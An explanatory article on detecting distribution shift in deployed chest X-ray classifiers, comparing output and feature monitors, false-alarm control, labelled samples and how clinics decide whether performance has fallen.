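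Testing each score separately can miss a change in how the scores vary together. This can't happen with a two-class classifier, because a single score determines the whole output. It is more of a concern with multi-label classifiers. Suppose 10% of patients have a high score for pneumonia and 10% have a high score for fluid around the lungs. If the share with both rises from 1% to 8%, neither score's distribution has to change, yet the share of patients with at least one high score falls from 19% to 12%.

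*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) makes the same point about input features. Its example is a set of points arranged in a cross, with a different label on each diagonal. Swapping the two labels leaves the distribution of each feature unchanged, so a detector that examines features one at a time misses the change.

A simpler option than MMD on the full score vectors is to count each pair of predicted class and runner-up, then apply the chi-square test to the counts. With three classes there are six possible pairs. In the example, the reference contains only three of them and the window contains only the other three, so even a small window would be enough to detect the shift. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, and many of the expected counts will be too small for the standard p-value to be reliable.

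### Outputs that match on purpose or by design

Someone who controls which cases reach the classifier and can see its outputs could also hide a shift deliberately, by choosing cases that keep the overall distribution of outputs looking normal. Neither output test would then raise an alarm, however different the cases were. A feature-based test is harder to fool because the features have to look normal too, but it compresses the images, so it can still miss shifts. If an operator has reason to fear manipulation, checking randomly chosen cases against independently confirmed labels is a better safeguard, because the manipulator can't know which cases someone will check.

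Ordinary software can hide a shift in the same way, even when nobody intends it. Suppose a clinic has room for 100 follow-up appointments a week, so its system always flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The flag rate stays at 10% even during an epidemic or after a scanner fault, so the predicted-label test can never raise an alarm. If the software also rescales each week's scores to a standard distribution, the class-score test cannot detect a shift either. The operator can avoid both problems by recording the classifier's scores before these adjustments and running the tests on those.

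## Deciding what an alarm means

After an alarm, the operator has three questions:

- Did the data change?
- Did the classifier's outputs change?
- Did its performance fall?

A change in the outputs implies a change in the data, but it doesn't imply that performance fell. Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 10% to 15% and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.9. The flag rate rises from 18% to 22%, which a test would detect given a large enough window, but accuracy stays at 90%. The share of flagged patients who have pneumonia rises from 50% to 61%, and the share of unflagged patients who have it rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. Whether a doctor would say the classifier had improved or got worse therefore depends on whether they are deciding whom to treat or worrying about missed cases.

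*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a calibration monitor and warns that it may also raise an alarm when a classifier becomes better calibrated.

### Features that change while the outputs don't

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used experiments to separate the three questions. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers and monitored the outputs for five diseases. Their feature monitor compared the network's internal features, which they reduced from 1,024 numbers per image to 64. Their output monitor compared the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into class scores. Both monitors compared 200 reference images with 200 recent ones, using an approximate form of MMD with a permutation test.

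Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If a logit were the sum of two features, adding 1 to one feature and subtracting 1 from the other would leave it unchanged. With 1,024 features and 18 outputs, there are more than 1,000 independent ways to change the features without changing any output. Badea and colleagues made such changes at three strengths in each of two classifiers. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output monitor raised none.

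The feature monitor's alarms were correct because the features had changed. But the classifier's outputs were the same as before, apart from rounding errors smaller than 10⁻¹³, so its performance could not have fallen.

An output monitor can also detect a shift that a feature monitor misses, so a feature monitor is not just a more sensitive version of an output monitor. In a follow-up with two other networks, the researchers made the smallest change to the features that would add a constant to every logit. The output monitor detected the two larger constants in both networks, and the Brier score, a measure of error, got worse. The feature monitor detected none of these changes.

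### Which signals predicted worse performance

Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in ten ways, including blur, noise, rotation and brightness, each at three strengths. With two classifiers, this gave 60 comparisons. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of them and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised a false alarm in 3 of 60 windows, so the feature monitor's higher rate wasn't due to a looser threshold.

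The researchers measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's score for a disease and the truth, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A score of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the disease is present and 0.64 if it is absent, so a lower Brier score is better. The researchers also measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

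To find out which signals could predict harm, they fitted a simple regression to nine of the ten types of alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth type in the other classifier. The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by the error from guessing the average harm of the nine types. A value below 1 means the signal predicted harm better than that guess.

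| Signal | Error in predicting Brier harm | Error in predicting AUC harm |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average scores | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Change in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on scores | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The change in average scores was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, while neither feature signal predicted it better than the guess. Part of this advantage arises because the Brier score is calculated from the same scores. For the AUC, the ranking of the signals reversed. Adding the same amount to every patient's logit changes the average score but not the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same and a monitor of average scores would wrongly predict that it had worsened.

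Badea and colleagues conclude that no signal is best for every kind of harm. That seems right, but the AUC results are a weak reason to prefer features to outputs, because the two signals had almost equal errors when both used MMD, and the researchers did not test the AUC differences for significance.

The study's results don't cover outbreaks or new referral rules, because software created all the damage and the patients never changed. The two main classifiers also had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance, but they kept the classifiers and disclosed the decision. The two networks in the follow-up had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772, and again the feature monitor detected every change that left the outputs unchanged, while the output monitor detected none. With these networks, however, the feature signals predicted Brier harm better than the guess,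 though still not as well as the change in average scores did.

Also, the 52% alarm rate comes from MMD, while the class-score test uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. In the 2019 benchmark, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected more shifts than MMD did on the same scores, so the class-score test might have had a higher alarm rate.

### A pandemic that barely changed the AUC

Kore and colleagues found a similar mismatch between alarms and performance in data from real patients. They used a classifier for 14 findings to study 239,235 chest X-rays, taken from 78,542 patients between 2016 and 2020. Their combined monitor signalled the first wave of COVID-19, but the classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

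A stable AUC is less reassuring than it sounds. Label shift doesn't change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within the sick and healthy groups. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC couldn't show whether the classifier would have misled a doctor about it. In addition, software extracted the true labels from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such labels less reliable.

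The output monitor's separate results were published only for simulated changes in the patient mix, not for the pandemic. In those simulations, which compared two sets of 4,000 images, it was nearly as sensitive as the combined monitor. The combined monitor's sensitivity varied a lot between groups. It detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30% before it detected the change. All the tests used MMD with no correction for repeated comparisons, so some of the alarms may have been due to chance.

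Averages can hide changes in performance. When the researchers added more patients from one hospital, the average performance measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for some findings changed more. After an alarm, an operator should therefore check performance separately for each disease that matters.

### Real changes that are too small to matter

With enough data, a test will detect changes that nobody needs to act on. If the reference sample and the window each contain 100,000 cases, the effective sample size is 50,000 and the critical value of D is 1.358/√50,000, or about 0.0061. A monitor could then raise an alarm even if the flag rate changed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points at any threshold.

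A large change can be harmless too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate.

Before looking at the window, the operator should choose the smallest change worth acting on. In a clinic with 1,000 patients a week, a rise of two percentage points in the flag rate means 20 extra follow-up appointments a week. If the clinic can handle 20 but not many more, two points is a sensible minimum.

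The operator can then compare this minimum with a 95% confidence interval for the change in the flag rate. For observed rates r₁ in a reference of n cases and r₂ in a window of m cases, the interval is approximately:

(r₂ − r₁) ± 1.96 √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/m)

| Reference and window | Flag rates | Interval for the change, in points | Conclusion with a two-point minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 10.0% and 10.3% | 0.04 to 0.56 | real, but too small to matter |
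| 5,000 and 1,000 | 10% and 15% | 2.6 to 7.4 | real and large enough to matter |
| 2,000 and 500 | 10% and 14% | 0.7 to 7.3 | real, but may or may not matter |
| 2,000 and 500 | 10% and 11% | −2.0 to 4.0 | no alarm, but a change that matters is possible |

For the class-score test, a simple rule is to raise an alarm only if D is significant and at least a chosen minimum, such as 0.05. The minimum matters only for large samples. With a reference of 2,000 and a window of 500, the critical value for one score is 0.068, so any significant D already exceeds 0.05. The critical value falls to 0.05 only when the effective sample size reaches about 740.

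A minimum for the whole clinic can hide serious harm to a small group. In the earlier example of a new machine for children, the overall D was only about 0.025, so the rule would suppress the alarm. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, ask an expert to set in advance the smallest group and the smallest fall in performance that matter. They argue that alarms about negligible shifts lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmission is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. If a tenth of the patients account for the whole difference, the model's accuracy for that group is 20 points lower in the second hospital.

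Even when a test ignores output changes below a minimum size, an alarm doesn't show how much performance has changed. Dolin and colleagues use a separate test for performance, which requires true labels and raises an alarm only if performance falls by more than a tolerance based on clinical needs.

### A year of weekly tests

If a clinic runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 0.05 level and nothing ever changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is:

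1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The expected number of false alarms is 2.6. In practice, weekly tests share a reference sample, so false alarms tend to cluster.

The table compares some simple remedies, still assuming independent tests. Its last column uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for one score.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at 0.05 | 93% | none |
| Test every four weeks at 0.05 | 49% | slower detection |
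| Weekly test at 0.01 | 41% | 1.4 times as many cases to detect the same D |
| Two significant weeks in a row at 0.05 | 11% | at least one extra week |
| Weekly test at 0.05/52 | 5% | 2.1 times as many cases to detect the same D |

The rule of two weeks in a row is easy to explain to staff but does little to protect against a bad reference, because the same sampling error affects both weeks. An operator can also simulate whole years without a shift and set the threshold from the results, as Saeed and colleagues did for shorter streams.

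Dividing a significance level of 0.05 by 52 gives a threshold of 0.00096. A test with 999 permutations can't reach it, because the smallest p-value it can produce is 0.001. A further Bonferroni correction across ten classes lowers the threshold below 0.0001, so the operator needs more than 10,000 permutations.

The false-alarm rate also affects how much staff should trust an alarm. Suppose an important shift occurs in two weeks of the year and the weekly test has 80% power to detect it. At the 0.05 level, the clinic can expect 1.6 true alarms and 2.5 false ones a year, so only 39% of alarms are real. At 0.05/52, about 93% are real, but power falls to 31%, so the test would miss most shifts that last only a week. It would still have about a 77% chance of detecting a four-week shift at least once.

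Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily monitoring on US income data with 14 columns. The population stability index, which compares two histograms and usually raises an alarm above a fixed threshold of 0.2, gave a false alarm every day when there were 50 cases a day. At that sample size, an index computed with ten bins averages about 0.18 in each column by chance alone, so at least one of the 14 columns will almost always exceed 0.2.

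The study is much weaker evidence on the drawbacks of correcting for multiple tests. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it. The supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average. Fourteen independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one on about half of all days, so the software may have applied the correction in both versions.

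### The first checks after an alarm

The operator should check the pipeline first, because this is quick and a software fault can account for any other findings. The checks are to confirm the classifier's version and the image preparation, rerun some reference images, and look for missing or duplicated images. A test run on unshifted data before deployment can reveal faults present at that time, but not faults introduced by later updates.

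Each output is also worth checking, because some may not respond to the input. Badea and colleagues found that their main classifiers' weights for seven of the 18 listed diseases were so close to zero that the scores were effectively constant. Testing those scores can't detect anything, and it makes the multiple-testing correction stricter.

The next step is to find which class's predictions changed, using each class's contribution to the chi-square statistic or the separate p-values for the class scores. The step after that is to compare the change across scanners, sites and groups of patients. If pneumonia flags rose on only one machine, that machine is the likely cause. If they rose on all of them, an outbreak or a new referral rule is more likely. These comparisons can suggest a cause but don't prove it, because among 20 scanners and patient groups, one will often look unusual by chance.

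If the images are available, run a feature-based test as well. The combination of results helps to decide where to look.

| Output test | Feature-based test | Reasonable first explanation |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | new patients or equipment, with an effect on the outputs |
| alarm | no alarm | a change in prevalence, which feature-based tests often miss |
| no alarm | alarm | a change the classifier ignores, or effects that cancel out |

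The combined detector, which distinguishes prevalence shift from covariate shift, makes this comparison more formal. But neither the detector nor the table can show whether the classifier's performance fell.

### Labelling a small random sample

Measuring performance requires some true labels. Suppose the classifier normally makes errors on 10% of patients, and the clinic obtains a reliable diagnosis for 100 randomly chosen recent patients. If the clinic treats 16 or more errors as evidence that performance has fallen, it will be wrong about 4% of the time when nothing has changed. It will detect a rise in the error rate to 20% about 87% of the time, but a rise to 15% only about 43% of the time.

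If prevalence is 10%, a random sample of 100 patients contains only about ten who are sick, too few to measure sensitivity well. If missed cases matter most, the clinic should take separate random samples of flagged and unflagged patients and weight the results by the size of each group.

The sample also has to represent current patients. Kore and colleagues warn that a labelling scheme based on the old patient mix can hide a fall in performance. Suppose the error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women. If the clinic's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the overall error rate rises from 9.2% to 18.8%. But if the clinic keeps labelling 90 men and ten women, it will still measure about 9.2%.

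Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more information from a small sample by adding labels from a second model:

1. The second model labels a large number of recent cases, and the operator counts how often the deployed classifier disagrees with it. Suppose this gives an error rate of 12%.
2. For 100 cases with true labels, the operator counts the classifier's errors twice. Suppose there are 15 according to the true labels and 11 according to the second model.
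3. The second model therefore underestimated the error rate by four points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

This estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample. A good second model makes it more precise than an estimate from the 100 labels alone. Zhang and colleagues let the deployed classifier serve as the second model, but this doesn't help when the measure is the share of wrong labels, because the two models' labels would then always match.

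The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. It limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks it, but it responds slowly to failures that begin late. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the error rate stays at its original 10% for 40 weeks, then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 40 weeks to reach 15%, even with perfect labels. An operator who needs a quick answer after an alarm should therefore examine recent cases separately.

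### Labelling the most unusual cases

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a different check in 2019, in which an expert labels the deployment cases that a domain classifier rates least like the reference data. The operator then compares these labels with the deployed classifier's predictions. If many of those predictions are wrong, the shift is probably harmful.

They report that this check distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones in their experiments, and that a good estimate of accuracy needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were cases. For 10,000 cases, that would be 10 to 100 labels. But even with a random sample and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 9.5 percentage points with 10 labels and 3 points with 100.

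Choosing extreme cases also biases the accuracy estimate. Suppose 5% of a window of 1,000 X-rays come from a faulty machine, and the classifier is 40% accurate on those and 90% accurate on the rest. The 50 most unusual images may all come from that machine, so the check would give an accuracy of about 40%. This would help find the fault, but it would greatly underestimate the accuracy for the whole window, which is 87.5%.

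The bias can go the other way. During an outbreak, the most unusual X-rays may be severe pneumonia cases that the classifier recognises easily, while it misses many mild ones. Or if a new machine prints a visible mark that has no effect on the diagnosis, the domain classifier would select images with that mark, and the check might miss a less obvious problem elsewhere.

If the clinic can label 100 cases, it could label the 50 most unusual ones and 50 chosen at random. It should report the two results separately, since only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy.

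### Making the decision

The operator can now compare performance with two kinds of limit. Dolin and colleagues describe a maximum drop from the original level and a minimum acceptable level. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 92% to 88%, it would meet a limit that allows a five-point drop but not one that requires 90% accuracy. A clinic should decide beforehand which limit applies, or whether both do.

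If performance has fallen too far, the remedy depends on the type of shift, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* emphasises. A change in prevalence may only require adjusting the scores or the threshold. A faulty scanner needs repair, and retraining the classifier on its bad images could make the classifier less accurate once the scanner is fixed. New diagnostic criteria usually require new labels and retraining. If errors could seriously harm patients, the clinic should stop using the classifier or have a doctor review every case, even before it knows the cause.

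When the fall in performance affects only some patients, the clinic may be able to limit the remedy to them. Singh and colleagues' method uses labelled data from before and after the shift to test whether performance fell by a large amount in any sufficiently large group. It then looks for input variables that could explain the fall. A variable remains a possible explanation unless the data provide evidence against it, so a small dataset can leave many possibilities. Someone who knows the hospital still has to find the real cause.

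A feature alarm with no change in the outputs calls for a milder response. Badea and colleagues recommend investigating the equipment, the image processing and the source of the data. They would withdraw the classifier only if there were further evidence from its outputs or from true labels, or if the hospital had already agreed on a rule that requires withdrawal.

If the labelled sample shows no fall in accuracy, the clinic can keep using the classifier, but it should record how much uncertainty remains. For example, ten errors among 100 patients match the usual error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

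### What a quiet monitor shows

When there is no alarm, the operator can conclude only that the outputs probably did not change by more than the test could detect. The confidence interval shows how large a change the test could have missed. With 2,000 reference cases and a window of 500, observed flag rates of 10% and 11% are compatible with a rise of four points. If the next three windows are similar, combining all four narrows the interval to between −0.9 and 2.9 points.

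The output monitor in Badea and colleagues' main experiment raised no alarm in 29 of 60 comparisons, even though the researchers had altered every recent image. Some of those alterations did little harm, but the lack of an alarm was not enough to identify which ones.

A clinic still needs labels after many weeks without an alarm, because new diagnostic criteria can make a classifier wrong without changing its outputs. Dolin and colleagues' framework tests performance only after another test has found a shift. That order makes sense because the framework includes a test that uses labels to detect concept shift. If a clinic replaced that test with an output test, it might never check performance after the criteria changed.

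A clinic should therefore label some cases on a fixed schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm. If it labels 25 randomly chosen patients a month, it will have 100 labels after four months, enough to detect most rises in the error rate from 10% to 20%.
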